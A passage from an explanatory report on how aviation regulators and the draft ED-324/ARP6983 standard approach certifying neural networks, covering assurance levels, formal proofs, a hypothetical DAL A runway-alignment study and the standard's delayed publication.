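- **Intent.** The specified behaviour is what the people who need the system actually want.
- **Correctness.** The product behaves as specified under the conditions it can be expected to meet.
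- **Innocuity.** Anything in the product beyond the specified behaviour causes no unacceptable harm.

A formal proof can support correctness when engineers can state the behaviour exactly. It does little for intent, because verification does not check whether the property was the right one. The FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. A network has no separate piece of code that an engineer could identify as unnecessary, and its unwanted behaviour may appear only for inputs nobody thought to specify.

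The runway-alignment system in the study is hypothetical, with cameras on the nose and both wings. The team assigned it DAL A for research purposes, after using a DAL D example in an earlier phase. In choosing among possible examples, the team gave high weight to whether it could publish the results and none to whether verification evidence already existed. Those criteria were reasonable for developing an argument, but the study does not show that the FAA would accept a camera network at DAL A.

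### A joint standard that is still a draft

Manufacturers want one set of rules that both the FAA and EASA recognise. For conventional software, both accept DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The equivalent for machine learning would be ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation equipment standards, and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop guidance on AI.

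SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), uses a W-shaped process similar to EASA's. It adds a machine learning layer between the existing standards for complete systems and those for individual software and hardware items. The first edition covers only supervised learning with weights fixed after training, and only IDAL C and D. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment requires a higher level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on initial guidance for IDAL A or B.

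The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. A team could follow every step and still produce a network with a dangerous fault, while the six characteristics at least describe the finished product. Zakrzewski's 2002 patent also gave priority to the finished network. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products, the company that owned the patent, as secretary of its side of the committee.

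A careful process for collecting data can reveal a situation that is missing from both the training data and the test data, which tests of the finished network cannot do. A proof would not replace that process unless its input set covered the missing situation.

EASA's main concern with the standard is timing, because it wants to draw on it in its rulemaking. It also wants the standard to apply to aircraft and air traffic services, cover every stage from data to integration, and reflect a wide range of industry practice.

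The publication date of ED-324 has slipped. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In early December 2026 EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December and a meeting on 7 December. The document of worked examples, once due in the second quarter of 2026, now has a target of 30 June 2027, as does a separate report on reinforcement learning. After publication, ED-324 will become a recognised means of compliance only when the authorities adopt it.

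Kirov predicts in the abstract of a 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, that formal methods "will play a large role" in bringing machine learning on board aircraft. Kirov develops such methods at Collins, and so has both expertise and a stake in the outcome. The prediction does not describe what ED-324 requires.

### The limits by assurance level

The cruise-level agreement and the main documents cover different levels:

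| Source | Highest level covered | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| FAA issue paper for the cruise-level adviser | DAL D | One function |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | IDAL C for supervised learning, IDAL D for unsupervised learning | Initial limits, to be reviewed with experience |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 draft | IDAL C | Supervised learning, fixed weights |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | No fixed ceiling | Low-risk uses first |
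| Paul and colleagues, 2026 | DAL A | Hypothetical system, not FAA policy |

EASA says it excludes IDAL A and B because experience is limited and some of the most demanding objectives lack means of compliance. The draft standard does not match these limits exactly. Air traffic software has its own scale, the software assurance level (SWAL), with 1 the most demanding. The draft extends to SWAL 2, which EASA's concept paper initially excludes.

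Developers also cannot avoid EASA's ceiling by dividing up the component that contains the network. In conventional systems, engineers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to one part because another part would catch its failure. The concept paper does not allow such reductions inside an AI component, which includes the software that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs. The paper leaves open how much credit a separate run-time monitor elsewhere in the aircraft could earn.

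Under these limits, the networks that could be approved soonest are those that least need formal proof. A pilot can ignore a poor altitude suggestion, and ordinary tests may be enough to show that poor suggestions are uncommon. A proof would be far more valuable at DAL A, where the permitted failure rate is so low that testing alone would take billions of independent trials. However, neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard yet offers a route to approval at that level.

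Small drones may be a way to gain experience with neural networks in flight. In its roadmap, the FAA suggests that DAL D could be appropriate for some drone systems even if their failure might cause a loss of control, because a crash would endanger fewer people than an airliner crash. A network could then control a function that matters to the flight without first meeting the standard for an airliner.

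For more critical systems, the FAA estimated in July 2024 that harmonised methods might be possible in three to five years if research and cooperation stayed focused. Cofer has suggested that authorities could approve small, well-defined networks at DAL A, with a proof and full learning assurance. This would need such methods, and neither the FAA nor EASA has adopted the suggestion in the documents described here.
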